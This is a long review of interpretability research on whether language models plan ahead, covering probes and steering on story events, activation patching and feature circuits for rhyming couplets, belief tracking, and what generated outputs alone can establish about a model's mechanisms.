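The most direct evidence about plots comes from *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the prompt "Write a long story" to four open-weight models, versions of OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 500 stories from each model at a temperature of 0.9, and turned off any separate reasoning mode so that the models could not plan the story in a written outline first.

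GPT-6 Sol read the finished stories and marked 23,355 main events, about 12 per story. It gave each event one or more of three labels. An internal event changes a character's mind or feelings, a social event changes a relationship or someone's standing, and a world-state event changes something physical, such as a lamp going out. The labels allow comparison between stories with different plots, but they are broad. "Social" covers both a wedding and a betrayal, so even a probe that predicted every label correctly would not show what was going to happen.

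Three people checked GPT-6 Sol's labelling of 30 of OLMo's stories. A majority accepted 91.9% of the events it had identified, compared with 28.6% of minor actions it had passed over. On the events that all three accepted, agreement between GPT-6 Sol's labels and the majority's had a kappa of 0.63 for internal events, 0.76 for social events and 0.85 for world-state events. Nobody checked the other models' stories this way.

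The researchers saved the hidden state at the end of each event and trained linear probes to predict the labels of the next event, the one after it, and so on. For each model they used 300 stories for training, 100 for choosing the layer and other settings, and 100 for testing.

They scored the probes by average precision. For social events, they ranked all the test positions by the probe's score. For each position that precedes a social event, they calculated what share of the positions ranked that high or higher also precede one, then averaged these shares. If two of four positions precede a social event and the probe ranks them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. If the probe gives every position the same score, the average precision is the proportion of positions that precede a social event.

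For the next event, the averages over the three labels were:

| Model | Same score everywhere | Length so far | Last three sentences | Better of two main text-only predictors | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.622 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

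The predictors in the middle columns use only the text. The two main ones use embeddings from a Google model, either of the whole story so far or averaged over its parts. The length predictor uses only the number of sentences and tokens written so far, but it achieves between a quarter and two fifths of the probe's gain over a constant score, so position alone can account for a good part of what looks like foresight.

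The probes still beat both main text-only predictors in all four models, by 0.04 to 0.09. They also scored higher than the predictor that used the last three sentences, although the margin for Qwen was only 0.034. Events were 344 characters apart on average, so the probes were usually predicting something more than a few words away. By the end of an event, the models' hidden states apparently contained information about the next one that was harder to extract from the embeddings. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger text-only predictor might close the gap.

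Beyond the next event, no model's probes significantly beat both main text-only predictors. OLMo's lead fell from 0.090 for the next event to 0.027 for the one after, and Gemma's fell from 0.081 to 0.012. For the fifth event ahead in Mistral's stories, the probe did worse than the better text-only predictor. The probes still did significantly better than a constant score for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma.

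The four-event result supports the claim that a story's earlier events make some kinds of later event more likely, and that the hidden states reflect this. If Elias has quarrelled with the village, a reader can also expect a reconciliation at some point. The result doesn't show that the model has worked out the fourth event. Only the result for the next event suggests that the hidden states contain more than a summary of the text, and that result compares them only with particular embeddings. Jung and colleagues interpret their findings in much the same way, as broad constraints on later developments and more immediate information about the next event.

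### Stored for later or useful now

Even if the hidden states indicate the next event, the model may not have computed that information to prepare for it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes information for a later prediction even though it doesn't help with the current one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and this happens to help with later ones too.

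If Elias and Mara have just quarrelled, the model needs to represent the tension between them to choose the next word, and the same tension makes a social event likely. A probe would therefore predict that event under either explanation.

Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing how models learn. In ordinary training, the computation at position *i* is adjusted to reduce the error there and at every later position that draws on it. If ℓⱼ is the error at position *j* and θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position *i*, the adjustment follows

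Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all *j* ≥ *i*

The terms with *j* > *i* reward the model for preparing something in advance. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a method they call myopic training. A model trained this way can still use its earlier hidden states, but it hasn't been trained to store anything in them for later. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must matter.

The first experiment used an artificial task that requires preparation. The model reads a series of numbers and sometimes has to give the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten. A small transformer can't easily calculate ten sines at once, so it does best to calculate each one when the number arrives, before it is needed. The model learned to do this with ordinary training, and its scaled error was below 0.1. After myopic training, the error was between 0.97 and 1.26, little or no better than the 1.26 it would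 get by always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to store information for later use.

Preparation made much less difference on ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model had a prediction error of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. But in a second family of models, myopic training increased the error more in larger models, and Wu and colleagues think pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

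*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In Gemma 2, the features most attributable to pre-caching contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than features that served the immediate prediction. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the task matters too. In models trained to find paths through a network, the early computation held a good deal of information about distant steps, but on strings from a formal grammar this information faded steadily with distance.

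None of these experiments settles the question for stories. Wu and colleagues trained on passages of 64 tokens, which is shorter than the average gap between two events in the stories that Jung and colleagues collected. Those stories also came from models about ten times the size of the largest one in the myopic experiments. Even pre-caching wouldn't necessarily be a plan. A model might store the colour of Elias's coat because stories often return to such details, without representing anything about how his story ends.

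### Pushing the story towards social events

Jung and colleagues also tested whether they could change a story by using what a probe had found. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state along that direction raises the probe's score. They took the direction for "the next event is social" and added it to OLMo's hidden states in one layer:

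**x**′ = **x** ± *k* · *s* · **v**

Here **v** is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, *s* is the standard deviation of hidden states along it, and *k* is the strength of the change. The team applied the change from the last token of the prompt onward. They generated 100 stories in each condition, including a control condition that used a random direction.

| Condition | Social events, *k* = 16 | Social events, *k* = 32 |
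|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| Towards social | 56.6% | 67.1% |
| Away from social | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| Random direction | 32.9% | 33.2% |

At a strength of 16, steering raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 24 in the other. Steering in a random direction lowered it by nearly 7 points, so part of the 24-point drop may come simply from disturbing the model. Compared with the random direction, the effects are +24 and −18 points. At strengths below 16, steering didn't reliably both raise and lower the share.

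The intervention also affected other types of events. At a strength of 16, steering towards social events reduced the share of internal events by 7 points and of world-state events by 10, even though an event can have all three labels. At 32, story quality also began to decline. Of the 100 stories steered towards social events, eight had disruptive repetition and seven contained no main events.

The same method failed in Gemma. Its probes were the best of the four at predicting social events, but in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering at strengths up to 4 had no clear effect. At strength 8, most stories broke down, and both directions lowered the share of social events. At 16, every story was degenerate and had no events to count. The layer or the way of scaling the change may not have suited Gemma, but comparing two models isn't enough to determine which. Researchers evidently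 can't judge from a probe's accuracy whether its direction will work for steering.

The OLMo result shows that changing hidden states along this direction changes what kinds of events the model writes. It doesn't show that OLMo normally uses the direction to prepare the next event. The researchers changed the hidden states at every token, and a constant push towards sentences about people dealing with one another would produce more social events even if the model never prepared them in advance. To test whether the hidden state at the end of one event influences the next event, they would have to change it only at that point.

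## Changing hidden states to test what drives the text

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change a hidden state at one point and see whether the text that follows changes. Most studies of planning do this with rhyming couplets, not stories. The second line should end with a rhyme for the first, so researchers know roughly which word to expect and where. They can also check whether planning for that word affects the words before it, because a line that ends in "rabbit" needs a different middle from one that ends in "habit". Stories are harder to test this way because an event, such as Elias's lamp failing, can happen in any sentence and be described in hundreds of ways.

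### Two methods applied to one couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". We can ask whether the model's hidden states at the line break, before it wrote "His", already determined the rhyme.

One way to find out is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run:

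1. Run the model on the original first line and note how the second line ends.
2. Run it on a first line with a different rhyme, such as "He saw a carrot and took it to bed", and save the hidden state at the line break in one layer, say layer 20.
3. Run the original line again. When the model reaches layer 20 at the line break, put the saved hidden state in place of its own and let it write the second line.
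4. Repeat this many times, with other layers and other pairs of lines, and count how often the second line rhymes with "bed".

If the line often takes the new rhyme, the hidden state at that point affects the rhyme. If the line still rhymes with "grab it", we learn less, because later tokens can still draw on the hidden states at those words. As a control, researchers can insert a hidden state from an unrelated sentence, which should disturb the model just as much without producing the new rhyme.

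Patching swaps thousands of numbers at once, so it can't show which of them matter. The saved hidden state might carry the subject of the other line as well as its rhyme. A feature circuit gives more detail. It relies on transcoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to imitate the small network in each layer of the model. A transcoder receives the same input **h**, turns it into a much longer list of features **z**, and uses those to approximate the small network's output:

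**z** = *f*(**W**₁**h** + **b**₁)

output ≈ **W**₂**z** + **b**₂

Training pushes most of the numbers in **z** to zero for any given token. The few that remain active are easier to interpret, such as features for rabbits or for words that rhyme with "it". To build a circuit for the couplet, researchers then do the following:

1. Replace the small networks with their transcoders, and add a correction for whatever the transcoders get wrong on this particular text.
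2. Keep the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain weighted sum, so researchers can calculate exactly how much every earlier feature contributes to it.
3. Start from the word "rabbit" and work backwards, keeping the features that contributed most.
4. Name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely.
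5. Suppress or strengthen those features in the original model and check that its output changes as the circuit predicts.

The last step is essential because the circuit describes a substitute for the model. The circuit also can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

### The rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features contributed to the second line's last word and also to "like", through features that are active before comparisons. The researchers had expected the circuit to show improvisation, in which the model writes most of the line and then picks a last word that rhymes and makes sense.

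The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit", and the middle of the line changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became a likely ending even though it doesn't rhyme. The same changes made at any other token had no effect.

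The researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", where the adjectives and the path lead naturally to an animal. But another success was "who tried to be helpful and green", in a poem about a bot named Claude, where nothing prepares the reader for "green". The 70% therefore includes lines that don't suit the injected word.

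Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. They acknowledge that, across all kinds of prompt, their circuits gave them satisfying insight only about a quarter of the time, and that the published cases are the successes. They rightly describe these cases as existence proofs. The couplet shows that a language model can represent a word several tokens ahead and write towards it, but not how often models do so.

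### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen based their definition of latent planning on this example. The internal representation of a later word or concept has to meet two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later on, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier text that makes the word or concept fit.

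They use a sentence about Texas to show why both conditions are necessary. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin". But the word "is" would be the same for any capital, so the model would have retrieved a fact early without planning the sentence around it.

A change of one word makes a better test. When the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the natural answer is "an accountant". It helps the model choose "an" over the more common "a" if it already represents "accountant". In the circuit for Qwen3 14B, features for accounting were active at the word "is", before the article. They activated features that favour "an", and the model wrote "an".

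Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models on 458 such descriptions, 353 of which called for "a" and 105 for "an". The smallest two, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. A second task used arithmetic, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Smaller models could work out the number but still write "there are 1 dog".

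The researchers then intervened on the features for the upcoming noun. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and making them five times as strong helped when a model had failed. This worked even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests they have a rudimentary form of the same mechanism. Intervening hardly affected the choice of "a", which a model can get right by default.

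The accounting features seem to raise the probability of "an" mostly through features that represent the choice of article. They might also raise it directly, perhaps because the two often occur together, but the effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented them from acting through other features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, though that is less plausible for "is 1 dog left". These are convincing cases of latent planning by the definition, but the model plans only one word past the article.

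### Couplets and short stories in the Qwen models

The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen models complete 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted. Its circuits looked different from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", and little in the first half of the line had to do with the rhyme. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought in the sound of "stayed".

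To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, given that the model rhymed only 60% of the time without the intervention.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared the middle of the original line with the middle of the line written under the intervention. They removed the last word from each line, kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, and had it supply the missing word. If the intervention had made the model prepare for the new rhyme, the new middle should have led to that rhyme more often. Both middles led to it equally often. The intervention had changed the wording without making the new rhyme more likely, so Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models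 seldom plan a line backwards from its rhyme.

They found a few features in the larger models that favour a specific word shortly before it appears, such as "night" before the model writes "in the night". To test whether these features could shape prose, they used them to steer the models on 100 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models often wrote the chosen word. When the output contained the word and was coherent, the larger models were more likely to build a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". But few outputs were coherent, contained the word and prepared for it, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the steering. The experiment shows that the larger models can adapt a phrase to a word imposed by steering, but not that they choose such words in advance when they write stories without steering.

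Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They reported backward planning in all 23 open-weight models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer from one rhyme to another, they averaged the hidden states over 85 first lines with each rhyme, subtracted one average from the other, and added 1.5 times the difference to a single hidden state at the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

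Their test for backward planning was also different. They removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. In every model, the new word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, so something in the rest of the line had evidently made that rhyme more likely.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, and a strong push towards a rhyme could hide a small contribution from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues removed that push, so their test can detect weaker preparation, but it can also pick up the effect of the second line's topic. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about stars, which makes "light" and "bright" likely whether or not the model has prepared a rhyme. Averaging over many lines reduces this problem but may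 not remove it, because words that rhyme with "night" have related meanings unusually often.

Maar and colleagues found that steering worked in all 23 models when they intervened at the last word of the first line. But the model has to rhyme with that word, so changing its hidden state may have much the same effect as changing the word. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has prepared something, but the effect there was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

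### Readable in three families, used in one model

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with patching on the same task, using Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted the rhyming word from a single hidden state. In the largest model of each family, they did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and in ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. On this evidence, all three models seem to prepare the rhyme at the line break.

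The patching results were very different. In one pair of prompts, the first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" or "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and the second line began "and hoped that". Inserting a hidden state from the "fear" prompt at the word "fright" could lead a model to write "and hoped that someone would appear". Insertions at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in all the larger models. Insertions at the line break worked only in Gemma 3 27B, where the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the rate at the line break was near zero in every layer.

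In Gemma 3 27B, patching worked at the last word in the early layers. Around layer 30, that effect dropped sharply and patching began to work at the line break, where its effect peaked at layer 33. Patching in hidden states from an unrelated sentence did not produce the new rhyme, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

Ma and Rui traced the move to a few attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. They ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word, then replaced the outputs of the top few with those from the other run. Replacing three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter version that changed only what the five heads had taken from the last word, the rate was 57%, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Randomly chosen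 heads had no effect.

These results show that the models write the same couplets in different ways only if they are about equally good at rhyming. A model that can't rhyme won't produce a new rhyme no matter where researchers intervene. Ma and Rui don't report how often each model rhymes without intervention. Maar and colleagues found that larger and instruction-tuned models rhyme more consistently, so differences in rhyming ability could affect the comparison.

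One of Ma and Rui's other experiments provides a rough check. They replaced the hidden states at one token in all layers at once. Doing this at the last word is almost the same as changing the word itself, because the text before it is identical and the model recomputes everything after it. The resulting rate therefore indicates how often a model rhymes with a word it has been given:

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word | New rhyme after replacing the line break |
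|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The 63% for Qwen3 14B is close to the 60% that Hanna and Ameisen measured directly, which is reassuring. The smallest Qwen model hardly rhymes, so its low figure at the line break isn't evidence about planning. But Gemma 3 12B rhymes about as well as Gemma 3 27B, and the two differ completely at the line break. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B also rhyme most of the time, so the larger models do seem to produce similar rhymes in different ways. Each figure comes from 100 completions of just five pairs of prompts, so small differences between models mean little.

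Even in Gemma 3 27B, later tokens can get the information needed to rhyme from either the line break or the last word. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break, to the last word, or to both. The model still rhymed well when only one was blocked, but could no longer rhyme properly when both were. A patch at the line break can change the rhyme in most completions even though the model can rhyme without attending to that position. Patching alone or blocking alone would have misled researchers about how much the line break matters.

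### How a model keeps track of what characters believe

A storyteller has to remember which characters know what. If Mara has been away from the lighthouse, she shouldn't know that the lamp has failed. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how Llama 3 70B handles this in very short stories.

All the stories follow the same template. Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model then has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, or what Bob believes it contains. The correct answer for Bob is "unknown".

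Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model labels each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. It stores the labels for Carla and the cup at the word "coffee", together with the label "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find "second drink", then uses that label to find the word "coffee". They call each of these steps a lookback, because the model leaves information where it is and returns to it only when needed.

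To test this, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea" and the label is "first drink". They took the hidden state at the last token before the answer in the second story and inserted it into the original story. If that hidden state contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the label, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", even though that is the wrong answer for both stories.

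Both happened, depending on the layer patched. Patches between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea". The model apparently represents the label first and converts it to the word between layers 52 and 56. "Beer" would be hard to explain if the patch had simply copied an answer across or disrupted the model's processing.

Other stories state that one character can see the other's actions. If Bob can observe Carla, he should know about the coffee. The researchers replaced hidden states in a story where he can't see her with those from a story where he can. In layers 10 to 23, replacing the hidden states at the sentence about who can see whom was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to "coffee". After layer 31, replacing those at the question and answer tokens was enough. In the layers between, they had to replace both. This fits another lookback, in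 which the visibility sentence and the later tokens hold matching labels.

The evidence for this mechanism is unusually detailed, and the researchers found similar results in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B. Each test used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results only describe how it succeeds. The stories have two characters and two objects, and the model answers a question about a finished story instead of writing one. A similar lookup could help a model keep its own stories consistent, for example by stopping Mara from mentioning a lamp she hasn't seen. But the lookup recalls earlier events, so this evidence doesn't show that a model prepares later ones.

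### Removing what makes a text a story

Apart from the event steering by Jung and colleagues, the 2026 work closest to plot looks at what makes a text a story. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) started with passages rated from 1 to 5 for agency (how prominent the characters are), event sequencing and world building. They searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for features that were more active in higher-rated passages. In Llama they found 1,211, about 0.1% of the features they examined.

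They then set these features to zero and had the models write. On the five-point scale, the average ratings of Llama's texts fell by 1.5 for agency, 1.2 for event sequencing and 1.0 for world building. Removing the same number of random features lowered each rating by about 0.1 or less. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of texts without knowing which features had been removed. In 78 pairs, the majority judged the text written with the random features removed to be more like a story.

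The random features are a weak control because the researchers did not match them to the agency features by how active they are, and removing rarely active features will rarely change the text. The kind of change is stronger evidence than its size. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unaltered Llama wrote about someone who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. Without the agency features, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began a set of instructions.

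The three dimensions did not separate cleanly. Removing Llama's agency features lowered the event-sequencing rating of its stories by 2.0 points, more than the 1.6 from removing the event features themselves. Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that characters may be central to how the model represents stories. The rating may also have fallen because it is hard to have a sequence of events once the text has turned into a repair manual. Automatic descriptions of many of the features mention only punctuation and sentence endings, so some features may track the style of fiction.

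One of their tests does involve plot, since the models had to choose the sensible ending to a four-sentence story. In English, removing the story features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. The features therefore help the models recognise how a story should continue, but the test doesn't show whether these features represent an ending before it appears.

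### From the end of a line to the end of a story

A rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, and "accountant" comes one word after its article. Events in a story are usually much farther apart, and an ending may come hundreds of tokens after the sentence that made it likely. Events also have no fixed wording. A model can use a feature for the word "rabbit" before writing it, but it might represent an event such as "the lamp fails" in many features or in none.

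The studies are also limited to older or smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the open-weight models in the planning studies have at most 70 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size, so today's leading models may plan further ahead, but researchers outside the companies that own them can't check this.

Patching could still be adapted to a story. An investigator could write two openings that differ in one sentence, so that Elias's oil is low in one and plentiful in the other, and follow both with the same paragraph about his supper. They would save the hidden states at the end of that paragraph in the low-oil version, insert them at the same point in the other version, and sample 100 continuations. Suppose that without the patch, the lamp fails in 80 of 100 continuations of the low-oil opening and 10 of 100 for the plentiful-oil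 one. If the patch raises the count from 10 to 70, the hidden states at the end of the paragraph carry most of the oil sentence's influence, as those at the line break do in Gemma 3 27B. If it raises the count only to 15, the model probably attends to the oil sentence directly while generating the continuation, much as most of the models attend to the word they have to rhyme with.

Even 70 failures would leave it unclear whether the hidden states represent the coming failure or just the low oil. To find out, the investigator could take hidden states from stories in which the lamp is likely to fail for other reasons, such as a cracked lens or a storm. If these hidden states also made the lamp fail, and the continuations did not mention a crack or a storm, then the hidden states probably contained information about the failure itself.

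That would satisfy only the forward condition. To check the backward one, the investigator could borrow the test that Maar and colleagues used on couplets, cutting the patched stories just before the lamp fails, deleting everything up to the end of the supper paragraph, and having the unaltered model continue what remains. If the lamp failed more often in these continuations than in those of unpatched stories cut the same way, the remaining sentences would have prepared for the failure.

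## What outputs alone can and cannot establish

Two programs can work in completely different ways and still write the same stories at the same rates. No matter how many of those stories someone collected, they couldn't tell from them which program had written them. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

### Two programs, the same stories

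Take a story with only two events. The evening is stormy or calm, and then Elias's lamp fails or keeps burning. The first program begins by tossing a coin to choose one of two plots, then picks events to suit it:

| Plot | Chance of a storm | Chance that the lamp fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 80% | 90% |
| Quiet night | 20% | 10% |

The second program has no plots. It makes the evening stormy in half of its stories. The lamp then fails in 74% of the stories with a stormy evening and 26% of those with a calm one.

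Both programs write a storm and a failed lamp 37% of the time, a storm and a burning lamp 13%, a calm evening and a failed lamp 13%, and a calm evening and a burning lamp 37%. This is no coincidence. If *t* is the plot and *e*₁ … *e*ₙ are the events, the first program writes a given story with probability

*P*(*e*₁ … *e*ₙ) = Σₜ *P*(*t*) ∏ᵢ *P*(*e*ᵢ | *t*, *e*₁ … *e*ᵢ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the same number is also equal to

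∏ᵢ *P*(*e*ᵢ | *e*₁ … *e*ᵢ₋₁)

So for any program that picks a plot first, another program can pick one event at a time and write the same stories at the same rates. To get the probability of the next event, the second program averages that event's probability across the plots, weighting each plot by how likely it is given the events so far. For example, after a storm, the disaster plot is 80% likely. The lamp fails with probability 0.9 in that plot and 0.1 in the other, so the second program makes it fail with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74.

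A standard transformer can't work exactly like the first program, because it has nowhere to store a choice of plot that isn't in the text. But it could arrive at the 74% in at least two ways. It might have learned a direct association between storms and failing lamps, or it might infer from the storm that a disaster is 80% likely and calculate the 74% from that. The model represents plots only in the second case. Benzon's hierarchy of probabilities resembles this case, while the view of Rettberg and Wigers, that language models simply predict strings of text, resembles the first.

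### Berries in the woods

Real programs can be just as misleading. Ryan's *Story generation then and now* describes two early story generators whose workings are fully known because people wrote all their rules by hand.

In TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan wrote at Yale in the 1970s, the user gives a character a goal. The program works backwards from the goal to make a plan, then carries it out in a small simulated world and reports what happens. In one story, John Bear is somewhat hungry, walks to a bush, takes the blueberries and is no longer very hungry.

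MINSTREL, a later program by Scott Turner, starts from an author's goal. It picks a theme, such as a hasty deed that someone regrets, and fills in a ready-made outline. In one story, Lancelot loves Andrea, sees her kissing a knight called Frederick and kills him, then learns that Frederick was her brother.

Andrea also picks berries. A reader would explain her trip and John Bear's in the same way, since both characters want berries and go to get them. In TALE-SPIN, the bear's hunger drives the whole story. But MINSTREL's plot required Andrea to be in the woods, and the program retrieved berry-picking from its memory as a reason for her to go there.

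The order of events in the Lancelot story is also a poor guide to how MINSTREL made it. The story opens with Lancelot losing a joust and destroying his sword in a rage, which seems to lead naturally to the killing. The program added this episode last, to foreshadow the killing that was already in the plot.

Ryan says that language models create stories from beginning to end "without the use of a top-down schema". The words do appear in that order, but it doesn't follow that the model computes them without such a schema.

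We can learn more about how the programs work from their mistakes. In one of TALE-SPIN's failed stories, Joe Bear asks Irving Bird where to find honey, and Irving refuses to say. Joe offers him a worm in return but doesn't know where to find one, so he asks Irving, who refuses again. Joe offers him a worm for that information too, and the story never ends. Meehan fixed this by preventing the program from giving a character a goal he already had. Even without seeing the code, a reader could guess from the loop that the program responds to each obstacle by setting a new goal. MINSTREL has Lancelot's horse carry him into the woods twice, each time to an unexpected discovery, because the program's memory held no other way to bring one about.

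### What stories can rule out

Stories can't single out one mechanism, but they can refute an explanation that predicts different stories. *Would this change your answer?* describes a model that turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the prompt contained "I love being accepted" instead of "I'm hooked on being accepted", the story remained a comedy. The phrase mattered, so a general tendency to make comedies gloomy can't be the whole explanation. An AI agent ran the experiments, and a complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars.

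Stories can also set a minimum for how much information the model uses. Take the two invented openings from the patching example, in which the lamp fails 80% of the time if Elias's oil is low and 10% of the time if it is plentiful. If each opening is equally likely, the lamp fails 45% of the time overall. The average amount that the ending reveals about the opening is

*I* = *H*(0.45) − (*H*(0.8) + *H*(0.1)) / 2 ≈ 0.99 − (0.72 + 0.47) / 2 ≈ 0.40 bits

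where *H*(*p*) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability *p*. One bit would be enough to identify the opening every time. The ending can't contain more information about the oil than the computation that led to it, so at least 0.40 bits must have passed through the model's hidden states. The figure doesn't tell us which hidden states carried the information or in what form. It is also only a minimum, since a model may represent facts that never affect the story.

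Unusual inputs can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same ordinary stories. Suppose an investigator adds thick fog to the opening, which neither version of the lighthouse model would have done. A model that has only learned to associate storms with failing lamps might ignore the fog, while one that infers plots might treat it as a sign of disaster. This works only if the investigator tries an input to which the models respond differently. Outputs alone can't distinguish two programs that respond identically to every possible input.

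### Different histories, the same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents two tests that compare which moves a model allows after different series of moves. The tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games and street maps. Each series of moves leads to a state, such as a position on the board, and that state alone determines which moves can follow.

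The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. A model that has learned the rules should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states, and the model should allow different continuations after each.

A model can make legal next moves without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions may also allow exactly the same moves for hundreds of turns.

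The tests therefore look for the shortest continuations that separate two states. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that the rules allow after the first history but not after the second, and *M* all the continuations that the model allows after the first but not the second. Then

recall = |*B* ∩ *M*| / |*B*|

Precision, conversely, is the share of the model's shortest separating continuations that the rules also allow after the first history but not the second. The random Connect 4 program has a recall of zero because it allows every move after every history.

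The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan, using the shortest routes for one model and random routes for another:

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe identifies the current junction | 91% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
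| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Journey still valid when each turn has a 1% chance of a random detour | 69% | 99% |

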